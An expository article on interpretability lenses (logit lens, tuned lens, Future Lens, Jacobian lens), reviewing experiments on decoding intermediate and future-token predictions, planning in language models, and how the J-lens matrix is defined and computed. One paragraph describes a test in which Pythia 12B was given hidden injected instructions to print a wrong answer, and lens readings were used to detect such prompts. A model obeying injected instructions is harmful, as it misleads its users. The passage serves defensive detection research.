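A derivative includes the later layers' response to a tiny push, although Nanda argues that such a push can't set off further processing and so the output only reflects what is already there. In the toy layer that squares a number, the push towards "dog" raised the logit of "cat" entirely because of that response. If the currency lookup responds in proportion to "Italy", a derivative taken on the Colosseum prompt will also point to "euro". Nanda's argument works better for the average over arbitrary prompts, since few of them involve currencies and the lookup is usually inactive.

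A translator can also replace only some of the later layers' computation. The same translator is used for every text, so one that turns "Italy" into "euro" gives the wrong answer when the prompt asks for Italy's capital. The right answer depends on the combination of country and question, but an affine map can only add up a contribution from each.

Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, say that the tuned lens accounts for too little of what later layers do. They wanted to find the attention heads that retrieve an answer from a long text when the question and the relevant passage share no wording. Their method scores each head by how strongly its output points towards the answer's row in the unembedding. This can underrate early heads, because later layers still transform their output. They argue that a translator can correct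 for some of this, but not for an MLP that turns a head's output into the answer nonlinearly.

They tried the correction on Gemma-3-27B, where their scores had done worse than a simpler method based only on attention. Most of the high-scoring heads stayed in layers 35 to 60, though two heads at layer 11 also stood out. Knocking out many of the top heads damaged retrieval more when the tuned lens had chosen them than when the uncorrected scores had, but knocking out only a few damaged it less, so the correction made the top of the ranking worse.

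### When skipping ahead is success

A lens that outputs "euro" at the middle layer is enough for someone who wants to know what the model is going to say and how early the evidence for it is present. Belrose and colleagues built the tuned lens to follow how the prediction develops, and it generally did this better than the logit lens.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares the layer after which the lens's top answer to a question stopped changing with how late in training Pythia 12B settled on its answer. Questions that the model learned later should need more layers. With the tuned lens, the two measures were positively correlated on all eleven tasks, and on eight of them the correlation was stronger than with the logit lens. On a task about duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.59 with the tuned lens and −0.34 with the logit lens.

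"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" also tests whether lens readings can reveal prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a model's input. In this test, they told Pythia 12B to print a wrong answer. A detector fitted only to the layer-by-layer readings from normal prompts had to flag the unusual ones. With tuned lens readings, it separated normal prompts from injected ones almost perfectly on five of nine tasks, and it usually did worse with logit lens readings. But a simpler method that needs no lens, measuring how far a middle-layer state lies from normal states, was perfect on the same five tasks and did worse than the tuned lens on only one of the nine.

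A third experiment gave models examples with wrong answers before the real question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the tuned lens's answers were more accurate at an early layer than at the last, where accuracy fell to chance. If the translators always gave the model's final prediction, the early answers would have been just as inaccurate. The later layers must have used the misleading examples in a way the translators couldn't reproduce.

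Researchers have since applied the tuned lens more widely, including to recurrent language models, which carry a running state from token to token (*Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024)). The tuned lens often shows an answer at an earlier layer than the logit lens does. In *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, for example, the circuit that leads from "best" to "worst" became visible six layers earlier. The earlier layers may have been assembling the answer in coordinates that the logit lens can't read, or "worst" may already have been predictable from "best". We can't tell which from the earlier reading alone, and intervening at those layers would give better evidence.

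*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) used interventions to test whether a lens can find the best layer for steering. The prompts included simple sums and lists such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,". On the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens never ranked the right answer first before layer 16, and its accuracy rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. The tuned lens ranked the right answer first two to five layers earlier, but the logit lens better predicted where steering would work. Adding a vector affected these answers in the late layers but not in the middle of the network.

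It makes sense that a lens that is worse at predicting the final output would do better here, because a steering vector needs to change the output, and predicting it accurately doesn't reveal which layer responds to steering. The result may not extend to other kinds of steering. Billa scored single-token answers, whereas Turner and colleagues' wedding vector changed the topic of a whole text and worked best at layer 6 of 48.

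Training a translator doesn't always improve results. In an exploratory check, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens, and their results did not change significantly. *LatentLens* (2026) reports similarly weak results for models that take in images as sequences of "visual tokens". Across four pairs of language model and image encoder, the tuned lens increased the share of interpretable readings by 1.8 percentage points on one and lowered it on the other three. The training set was small, at about 1.15 million visual tokens, but more data might not have helped. Developers usually don't train such models to predict a word after each piece of an image, so the final output at those positions may be a poor training target for the tuned lens.

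*Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) uses the tuned lens for the task where the criticism applies most. The researchers look for the unspoken link in two-step questions, like "Italy" in the question about the Colosseum's currency. They read the state at the last token of the first entity's name, both in the question and in the first step of the model's written reasoning. At the end of "Colosseum", a translator has learned to predict the word after the name, which is rarely "Italy". The researchers count the link as present if its first token is among the top 100 at any layer in either place. This generous criterion makes up for some of what the lens misses, but it also gives a related word many chances to appear by association.

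## Can tokens further ahead be decoded from one hidden state?

The tuned lens learns to predict the final state at the position it reads from. The same kind of map can also be trained to predict the final state at a later position, which can then be decoded into a guess at a later token. *Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tests this and three other decoding methods on GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. In the paper's main example, the model continues the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". The paper tries to decode all three words, "New", "York" and "City", from a single layer's state at "in".

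### Four decoders

Two of the methods are linear. The first works like a tuned lens aimed further ahead:

$$\hat h_L(t+N) = f_{\ell,N}\big(h_\ell(t)\big)$$

Here $f_{\ell,N}$ is a linear map that uses the state at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ to predict the final state $N$ positions later. The model's own output step then turns that predicted state into tokens. With $N = 0$ the target is the next token, "New", and with $N = 1$ it is "York". The second method skips the predicted state and maps $h_\ell(t)$ directly to a score for every token. Each map works for one chosen distance, whereas the Jacobian lens averages effects over all later positions.

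The other two methods use activation patching, which makes the model's own later layers the decoder. Pal and colleagues copy the hidden state at the token "in" to the last token of an unrelated prompt, such as "Hello! Could you please tell me more about", at the same layer. If the state contains enough information, the model should continue that prompt with "New York City".

When this fails, the prompt may be the cause, so they also trained a prompt for each layer. Each consists of ten vectors that take the place of word embeddings and needn't match any real words. They kept the model frozen and adjusted the vectors until the model's predictions after the transplant were as close as possible to its predictions in the original text. Training on $N = 1$ worked best, and the resulting prompts also worked at other distances.

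Pal and colleagues help the two transplant methods, but not the linear maps, by supplying the true tokens that come just before the target. To decode "York", they first append "New" to the unrelated prompt, and to decode "City" they append "New York".

### How often they are right

The test set contained 1,000 positions from the Pile (GPT-J's training data) where the model predicts the next token correctly. The table shows the percentage of positions where each method's top token matched the model's own, at the method's best layer.

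| Method | Next token ($N=0$) | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear map to the vocabulary | 85.7 | 27.5 | 19.4 | 14.7 |
| Linear map to a later final state | 98.0 | 29.2 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| Transplant into a fixed prompt | 97.0 | 20.8 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| Transplant into a learned prompt | 97.0 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 46.9 |

A bigram model, which relies only on how often one token follows another, scored 20.1 percent at $N = 1$. The learned prompt more than doubled that score, the linear maps beat it by seven to nine points, and the fixed prompts barely beat it.

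The linear maps get worse with distance, but the fixed prompts get better, likely because of the appended tokens. With "New York" already in the prompt, GPT-J might well produce "City" whatever state one transplants. The learned prompt's 46.9 percent at $N = 3$ therefore probably overstates how much the state contributes, while the linear map's 15.8 percent leaves out anything a linear map can't extract. Transplanting states from unrelated texts, with the same tokens appended, would show how much the state adds.

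Accuracy is highest at the last layer for the next token, but for later tokens the learned prompt does best around layer 14, in the middle of the network. Pal and colleagues suggest that the middle layers encode information about these later tokens. But the method itself would cause some decline in accuracy towards the last layer, because a state transplanted after the last attention layer can't affect later positions.

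Accuracy on named entities was similar or slightly lower, so long names like "New York City" don't explain the result. Accuracy was higher when the model was more confident in its next token. At $N = 1$, the learned prompt was right 95 percent of the time when that confidence was at least 90 percent, and 26 percent of the time when it was below 30 percent.

Pal and colleagues also built a visualization that shows a four-token prediction for every layer and position. For the prompt "Marty McFly from", the layer 25 hidden state at "from" yields "Back to the Future". They write on the project's web page, *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (2023), that the model at this point "already knows that it wants to say" the title.

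### Predictable, used or prepared?

That wording goes well beyond the evidence. The experiments show that later tokens can be predicted from the state. They do not show that the model uses information in the state when it computes those tokens, or that it prepared this information for later use.

Suppose the state at "in" contained a strong prediction of "New" and nothing about "York". A decoder trained on enough text would still print "New York City", because it would have learned that "York" tends to come after "New", and "City" after that. The model could also produce the phrase without planning it, because "New" will be part of its input by the time it has to predict "York". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably predict many of the model's future tokens, but the task requires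 no planning.

To show that the model uses the information, we have to intervene on the hidden state. If we replace the state at "in" with one from a prompt about the Hollywood Bowl, the model may write "Los Angeles", but "Angeles" could follow simply because "Los" is now in the text. We would have to keep "New" in the text, change the state at "in", and check whether "York" becomes less likely. Even if it does, that wouldn't show that the model was preparing to predict "York", because it may have worked out the city to predict "New", and later positions may just reuse the result.

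Hanna and Ameisen found that being able to predict a later word from a hidden state doesn't mean that replacing the state will change the word. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for a second sentence that introduces a new animal. From the state at the end of the prompt, a small probe could predict which of four common animals Llama-3-8B would choose, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 (1 is perfect). They then replaced the states at that position, in every layer, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. In all the models they tested, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10 percent of the time, and usually the original animal didn't change. The models could still attend to the rest of the original prompt, so perhaps the choice of animal depended mostly on the story.

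### Does training reward preparation?

Training a language model to predict the next token can also lead it to prepare for later tokens, because the error at a late position depends on the earlier states that position attends to. Training therefore adjusts how the model computes those earlier states, even if the change does not improve the predictions made there. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) calls this pre-caching. The paper's alternative explanation is the breadcrumbs hypothesis, which holds that the features that best predict the next token also happen to be the ones later positions need.

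To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which later positions can still read earlier states, but errors at later positions can't change how those states are computed. If myopic models predict much worse than ordinary ones, pre-caching matters.

They first built a task that ought to require it. The model receives a sequence of random numbers $x_n$, and at each position it must output either the current number or

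$$\sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

A two-layer model would have difficulty computing ten sines at once when the sum is due. It can more easily compute $\sin(10x_n)$ at each position, where the value has no immediate use, and add the stored values later. The ordinary models appeared to do this, since linear probes could recover the sine after the first layer. When the sum was due 30 percent of the time, the ordinary model's normalized error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero.

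On real text the difference was much smaller. The smallest GPT-2 architecture (124 million parameters) reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, where lower is better. A version that couldn't use earlier positions reached 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94 percent of the benefit of context. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, at least for small models and the 64-token texts used in training. In the Pythia family, the gap between ordinary and myopic training grew with model size, up to the largest model tested (2.8 billion parameters). The Pythia runs started from normally trained models, which makes the size of the gap harder to interpret.

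Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for ordinary training and 3.29 for myopic training. Their myopic training is stricter because it also stops later errors from training the matrices through which attention reads earlier states, which Wu and colleagues allow. Part of their gap may therefore arise because the myopic models learn to read earlier states less well.

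Rofin and colleagues point out another reason a model may compute features that seem useless. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so it may compute a feature that helps at some positions even at those where it doesn't help. A feature with no bearing on the next token is therefore not proof of pre-caching.

Rofin and colleagues then tested whether pre-caching explains the success of decoders like the linear ones in *Future Lens*. They used a sparse autoencoder to split Gemma 2 2B's hidden states into many candidate features, then removed each feature in turn and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. They also trained linear maps to decode tokens up to five positions further ahead. The features that mainly affected later predictions tended to contribute less to these maps. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs,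 but it covers only linear decoders, and a learned prompt may pick up information that these decoders miss.

### When a later word constrains an earlier one

Planning is easier to detect when the model must choose its next words to fit a later one. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) therefore defines a model as planning only if it represents a future token early and that representation influences the tokens leading up to it.

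*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known example, from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that suppressing the directions for "rabbit" at the end of the first line produced "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The intervention changed the words before the rhyme as well as the rhyme. But the evidence consists of a few examples from one closed model.

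Hanna and Ameisen looked for a simpler form of planning in the open Qwen-3 models. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose "an" over "a" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". The researchers found features for the planned word that were already active at "is". Setting these features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases where the models had failed.

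These models therefore use a representation of a later word. This is planning but not pre-caching, because representing "accountant" helps to predict the next token, so myopic training would reward it too.

The evidence on rhymes in open models is more mixed. Hanna and Ameisen could steer the larger Qwen-3 models to a new rhyme about 40 percent of the time, but they found no clear sign that the preceding words led up to it. The steered models were just as likely to reach the new rhyme when given the unsteered second line without its last word.

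Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and conclude that implicit planning is universal. They had each model write a second line, deleted the first line and the final word, and let the model fill in the ending. The original rhyme sound came back more often than chance, and steering the model towards another sound likewise made that sound more likely. This test is probably more sensitive than Hanna and Ameisen's, which left the first line and the steering in place, so the model could find the rhyme whether or not the preceding words suited it.

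But Maar and colleagues mostly steered at the last word of the first line, where the rhyme sound belongs to a word the model has just read. If a model plans its rhyme before starting the second line, one might expect to find the plan at the line break. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked there in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In the largest model of each family, linear probes could decode the coming rhyme word much better from the newline token than from the tokens after it. But on ordinary text, probes for the token eight positions ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

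They then replaced the newline state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme. Replacing it at the best layer made Gemma-3-27B switch to the new rhyme 63 percent of the time. Ma and Rui traced most of this effect to five attention heads that carry information from the rhyme word to the newline. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same replacement had almost no effect, while replacing the state at the rhyme word worked well. Both models kept getting the rhyme from the original rhyme word, even though a probe could decode the rhyme from the newline state.

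## How does the Jacobian lens estimate what an intervention will do?

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which tokens a model would become more likely to produce, now or later, if someone pushed its internal state slightly in a given direction. A decoder trained on later tokens, by contrast, can learn to output words that the state merely makes predictable. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the J-lens in July 2026. It is computed from the model's derivatives on ordinary text, so it doesn't have to be trained on correct answers.

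### From one push to an average

Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector $\delta$ to the state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, then lets the remaining layers run. For each position $t'$ from $t$ onwards, one Jacobian predicts the change in the final state:

$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\delta$$

This approximates the push's total effect.

A passage of 128 tokens has 8,256 such pairs of positions, each with its own Jacobian, and another passage has different ones. The J-lens replaces them all with their average. Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, write it as

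$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over starting positions, positions at or after each starting position, and many prompts. The result is one square matrix per layer, with one row and one column for each dimension of the residual stream.

Multiplying $J_\ell$ by a push estimates the change in the final state, averaged over positions and texts. Multiplying the result by the unembedding estimates the change in every token's logit, ignoring normalization. Once $J_\ell$ has been computed, these estimates take very little compute.

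### Reading a state

To get a list of words, the J-lens multiplies the matrix by the state itself and then applies the model's usual output step:

$$\text{JLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is exactly the logit lens.

The formula is odd in one respect, because a derivative describes the effect of a change and $h_\ell$ is a whole state. The usual linear approximation starts from a known output and adds the estimated change:

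$$f(h_0 + \delta) \approx f(h_0) + J\delta$$

Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) note in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* that the J-lens drops the starting term $f(h_0)$. The remaining term treats the entire state as the change being added. The top words are those whose scores would rise most if someone added a little more of this state in the middle of an average text.

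*Silent Alarm* (2026), which uses the lens to compare how models recognize danger, therefore warns against treating the readout as a next-token prediction. The softmax still produces percentages that add up to 100, but they don't estimate how likely each token is to come next.

In an earlier toy example, the later layers add (−2, 0) on every text, so the state (2, 1) ends up as (0, 1) and the model gives "dog" 73 percent. A constant has a derivative of zero, so the Jacobian is the identity, and the J-lens gives "cat" 73 percent, just like the logit lens. A tuned lens would have learned to subtract 2 and would predict "dog". The J-lens forecasts the wrong word here, but it correctly estimates the effect of an intervention, because raising the first number by 0.1 raises the logit of "cat" by 0.1 whatever constant the later layers add.

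*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article with its own small experiment, applies both lenses to Google's Gemma-3-4B, which has 34 layers, on the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appear after layer 26 and "eight" at layer 29. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to 24, before the top words become body parts such as "legs" and "claws". "Spiders" would be a poor next word after "has", but it is a step toward the number of legs, and the model might well use the word a little later.

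### A word for now and a word for later

Suppose again that the toy model has a state of (2, 1), with unembedding rows (1, 0) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". This time, attention copies the second number to the next position at three times its size, and a later layer then erases it at the current position. The first number stays where it is. So the first number affects only the present output, and the second affects only the next one:

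$$J_{\text{now}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{next}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

If these are the only two positions to average over, then

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The table shows how the state reads through each map, without normalization.

| Map | Result for (2, 1) | Top word |
|---|---|---|
| Identity (logit lens) | (2, 1) | "cat", 73% |
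| Present position only | (2, 0) | "cat", 88% |
| Next position only | (0, 3) | "dog", 95% |
| Average of the two | (1, 1.5) | "dog", 62% |

The model is about to output "cat", but the J-lens ranks "dog" first because the state has a larger effect on "dog" than on "cat" when we count both positions.

But averaging removes the timing. If we swapped the two matrices, the second number would affect the current output and the first would affect the next, but the average and the reading would stay the same. A user who sees "dog" at the top can't tell whether the state makes it more likely at this position, at the next one or twenty tokens later. The model may also never output "dog", because the state's influence on later outputs can be too weak to make it the chosen token at any position.

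Papers that use the lens don't all take the average in the same way. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) adds up the effects on later positions instead of averaging them. In the toy model this gives (2, 3) instead of (1, 1.5), but the two vectors point the same way, so normalization removes the difference. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes a more important change by defining the average to begin at the next position. In the toy model this would leave only (0, 3) and remove "cat" from the reading.

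Including later positions loses the timing, but it lets the J-lens detect information that the model retrieves before it is needed. Neel Nanda, in his part of the commentary by Dehaene and colleagues, gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves much of its stored information about the man, including "basketball" and "Chicago", before the sentence shows which fact it will need. "Basketball" is very unlikely to come right after "Jordan", so a tool that considers only the next token is unlikely to show it. A derivative from "Jordan" to the output at "of" does detect it. Nanda reports that in Anthropic's own tests, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position did only slightly better than the logit lens, and that including future tokens accounted for most of the improvement.

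### One direction for each word

We can also use the lens one word at a time. Each row of the matrix $W_U J_\ell$ belongs to one token and is as long as the residual stream. These rows are the J-lens vectors. If $u_w$ is the unembedding vector of the word $w$, its J-lens vector at layer $\ell$ is

$$v_{\ell,w} = J_\ell^\top u_w$$

where $J_\ell^\top$ is the matrix with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying this vector by a push, entry by entry, and adding up the products gives the estimated change in the word's logit.

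The toy layer that squares a number has a Jacobian with the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1) at the state (1, 1). If we use this Jacobian as the lens matrix, the J-lens vector for "cat" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dog" is (0, 1). The "cat" vector has a 2 where the unembedding row, (1, 0), has a 0, because the layer turns part of the second number into evidence for "cat".

Komanduri and colleagues print the formula without the transpose. Taken literally, their version would give (1, 0) for "cat" here and leave out the layer's response.

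*Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) uses these vectors to label parts of an image. A language model receives the image as a grid of patches, and the researchers label each patch with whichever of two candidate words, such as "dog" and "grass", scores higher. A word's score is the product of the state and the word's J-lens vector, which they averaged over 23 images instead of a text corpus. They don't need the full matrix because they compare only a few words. One backward pass per word and image gives the derivative of that word's score with respect to every earlier state.

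For steering, an experimenter can add a J-lens vector to the state. Komanduri and colleagues scale it to the length of the state first:

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha\,\frac{\|h_\ell\|}{\|v_{\ell,w}\|}\,v_{\ell,w}$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$, the added vector is a tenth as long as the state. Of all vectors of a given length, the one along $v_{\ell,w}$ has the largest estimated effect on the logit of $w$, but adding it can also raise the logits of other words. In the toy model, adding the "cat" vector (1, 2) raises the logit of "cat" by an estimated 5 and that of "dog" by an estimated 2. Because the vector comes from an average over other texts, experiments are needed to check whether real models respond as estimated.

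A model's vocabulary has many more tokens than its residual stream has dimensions. The largest GPT-2 would have 50,257 J-lens vectors in a space of 1,600 dimensions, so infinitely many combinations of them could produce the same state. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few vectors at a time, usually at most 25, and only with weights of zero or more. They call the set of states that can be built this way the J-space. As *J-Space* points out, this is not a space in the usual mathematical sense, since the sum of two members can require more than 25 vectors.

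### What the averaging keeps

Suppose a push raises "cat" by 2 in half of all texts and lowers it by 2 in the other half. Its average effect is zero, so the J-lens doesn't detect it, however much the model relies on it in each text. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache consider the averaging central to the method because it separates what a model is generally ready to report from what happens to reach the output in one context.

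Ostrow and colleagues work out more exactly which directions survive. For a push $v$ of length 1, they split the size of the averaged effect into three factors:

$$\|J_\ell v\| = a(v)\;\rho_\tau(v)\;\rho_c(v)$$

The factor $a$ is the average size of the effect on a final state. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_\tau$ is the fraction that remains after averaging over later positions within a text, and $\rho_c$ is the fraction that remains after averaging over texts. A direction scores high if its effect is large and similar across positions and texts.

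A document's topic should influence many later positions in much the same way. The current word's part of speech should have less consistent effects, because what it implies changes from word to word. Ostrow and colleagues give "today is opposite day" as an example of a context that changes the effect of other information, which would lower $\rho_c$.

If a push changes a logit by +1 at the next position and by −1 at the one after, then $a$ is 1 but $\rho_\tau$ is 0, because the two effects cancel in the average. For such cases, Ostrow and colleagues propose a family of lenses that multiply the effects at later positions by a wave before averaging. With weights of −1 and +1, the two effects become −1 and −1 and no longer cancel. A set of these lenses would recover some information about how an effect varies across positions, such as whether it is steady or alternates, but the tests of their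 selectivity use an artificial task with hidden states arranged on rings.

Large effects also count for more in the average than small ones. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the squared size of the Jacobian for each pair of positions in Qwen3-8B in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the total, and this concentration increased in later layers. Many of the strong pairs linked a position to itself or to a close neighbour. The rest involved a few positions that either affected many later ones or were affected by many earlier ones. So although the definition weights every pair equally, the matrix mostly reflects a minority of them, and near the end of the network it mostly reflects the state's effect on the next token.

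### One text, one relation or all texts

The J-lens applies the same matrix to every text, but one can instead compute a new matrix for each text. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) does this for whole models, from the input embeddings to the final state. For models in the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, these matrices reproduced the output with a relative error of around one in a million.

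Multiplying an ordinary Jacobian by the input doesn't generally reproduce the output. In the toy layer, the squaring function has a slope of 6 at an input of 3, and 6 × 3 is 18, whereas the square is 9. Golden instead freezes part of the computation at the values it has on the given text. If we write the square as $y \times y$ and freeze one of the factors at 3, the slope is 3, and 3 × 3 is 9. In a transformer, Golden freezes the attention weights, the divisor in each normalization and the nonlinear part of each MLP's activation function, which makes the rest of the computation linear.

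However, the frozen version is worse at predicting the effects of interventions. If the input rises from 3 to 3.1, the square rises to 9.61. The ordinary slope predicts 9.6, but the frozen one predicts 9.3 because it holds one factor at 3 when both would change. Golden says that the match holds only at the exact input. A matrix that reproduces what a model does on a text can therefore predict poorly what the model would do after a change, which is why the J-lens uses ordinary derivatives.

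Between one text and all texts lies the approach of Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, who average over examples of a single relation. One of their examples is "Miles Davis plays the trumpet". They look for a map from the state at the end of "Miles Davis" to the final state that predicts "trumpet", and want it to work for other musicians and their instruments too. If $f$ is the model's own computation and $J_i$ its Jacobian for the example subject $s_i$, the map is

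$$f(s) \approx \beta W s + b, \qquad W = \text{mean}_i\,J_i, \qquad b = \text{mean}_i\big[f(s_i) - \beta J_i s_i\big]$$

$W$ has the same form as $J_\ell$, but with a narrower average and one chosen output position. The map also keeps the constant term that the J-lens drops. With $\beta = 1$, that constant can be so much larger than the part that depends on the subject that the map gives nearly the same instrument for every musician. A larger $\beta$ increases the subject-dependent part.

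*Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) also describes a version with neither the constant nor $\beta$, which is the J-lens formula for a single relation. It uses only the average Jacobian, which would be enough if the relation were truly linear.

Using one map per relation works much better for some relations than for others. Rohweder and colleagues fitted such maps on OLMo-3-7B, using eight example subjects for each. The map for a country's capital gave the same top answer as the model 87.5 percent of the time, while the map for a person's father did so only 7.5 percent of the time. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the layer and $\beta$ using the same subjects on which they scored the maps.

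The entity lens averages Jacobians over things of one type, such as countries, which is broader than a single relation but narrower than all text. It puts each country's name into the prompt "{} is known for" and takes the Jacobian at the name. The simplest form multiplies the average Jacobian by the state for a new country. Another form first subtracts the states of the other countries. For Russia, this second form should favour "vodka" or "Kremlin" over "Europe", which Russia has in common with Spain and Italy.

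The subtraction made the result sensitive to the comparison group. For a French person's native language, comparison with Spaniards moves "French" up the ranking, while comparison with other French people moves it down. Still, how highly the subtracting form ranked the model's answers predicted fairly well which relations would have accurate maps (rank correlation 0.74 across 28 relations), even though its input didn't specify the relation. Rohweder and colleagues conclude that much depends on what the state for "Russia" already contains before the model reads a question. The lens predicted the extremes poorly. For example, maps for a name's gender were more accurate than it predicted, probably because there are only two possible answers.

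The texts a user averages over determine which effect the lens estimates. The J-lens matrix estimates what a push does in general, and the entity lens estimates what it does when the text is about to mention what a country is known for. A push that has an effect only in sentences about currencies could show a large effect in a map fitted on currency questions and almost none in the J-lens.

Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*, use derivatives in another way that looks deceptively similar. A jet is an approximation of a function around a chosen point. The zeroth-order jet is just the function's value there, the first-order jet adds the slope, and higher orders add curvature. Chen and colleagues show that the logit lens is the zeroth-order jet of the model's output step around the intermediate state. The obvious next move is to add the slope:

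$$D(h_L) \approx D(h_\ell) + D'(h_\ell)\,(h_L - h_\ell)$$

Here $D$ is the output step, meaning normalization and unembedding, and $D'$ is its Jacobian.

Unlike the J-lens, this method uses only the slope of the output step, and it takes the contribution of the layers in between, $h_L - h_\ell$, from the actual run. In a model without normalization, $D$ would be linear and the first-order reading would equal the model's output at every layer, so it is less impressive that first-order readings were closer to the output than the logit lens was. They did look more meaningful on GPT-Neo-2.7B, where the logit lens does badly. Each jet is computed for a single run, so the method needs no corpus. It also gives the exact remainder that the approximation leaves out, which the J-lens doesn't give for the specific text a user is examining.

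### Computing the matrix

Deep-learning software works backwards from a single number at the end of the network to compute its derivative with respect to every earlier number. For the J-lens, each backward pass gives one row of the Jacobian for all layers and positions at once. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, a research engineer's analysis, describes how to repeat this for each entry of the final state, stack the rows, and average over positions and prompts. With the largest GPT-2, this would take 1,600 backward passes per prompt.

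Wang and colleagues take a shortcut to include the later positions, adding up the final states at all the positions they use and differentiating the sum. A push at position $t$ can't affect outputs before $t$, so the derivative at $t$ includes only effects on position $t$ and later ones.

The text is usually ordinary prose in short passages. Wang and colleagues used 1,000 passages of 128 tokens from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and left out the first 16 positions of each. *Anthropic's J-Lens* skips the same number because early positions act as attention sinks, which many attention heads attend to regardless of the text's content. Nanda's team skipped only the first four, where the states were unusually large. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* also leaves out the last position. Nothing comes after that position, so it can affect only itself, and including it makes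 the matrix too similar to the identity.

Gurnee and colleagues averaged over 1,000 prompts. Fewer seem to be enough for many purposes:

- Yan and colleagues used 200 passages, and *Silent Alarm* used 100.
- *J-Space* puts the minimum for a usable lens at about 100, with modest gains up to 1,000. The Gemma lens behind its spider example used 616.
- Nanda, citing the original paper's tests, says that ten prompts of 128 tokens work almost as well as 1,000 and that even one gives respectable results. His own team used 25.

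Ten prompts come to 1,280 tokens, whereas training a tuned lens takes about 66 million. Ten can be enough because each prompt supplies thousands of pairs of positions, and nothing has to be learned by trial and error. But prompts from the same few sources may miss directions that matter only in, say, computer code, even if the average score is good.

The backward passes take the most compute. Nanda's team fitted a lens on Qwen3.5-397B, an open model with 397 billion parameters, in about an hour on eight H200 graphics processors, using only four prompts. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* describes a more thorough fit, with 250 prompts, on a model whose residual stream has 6,144 numbers. Each prompt took almost nine minutes on eight H200s, and the whole fit took 18.6 hours on two such machines running in parallel. The online tutorial *The Jacobian lens* reports that fitting a lens on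 a model with 0.8 billion parameters took 11 hours on a laptop, using 100 prompts. Each model needs to be fitted only once, and anyone can then apply the saved matrices to new text.

Random sampling can reduce the number of passes. The Llama-3.1-8B lens in *jspace-lenses* used 32 random projections, whereas a full computation would need 4,096 passes per prompt. Each pass differentiates a randomly weighted sum of all the entries in the final state. Multiplying the result by the same weights gives a noisy estimate of the whole matrix that is correct on average, and the noise shrinks with more prompts.

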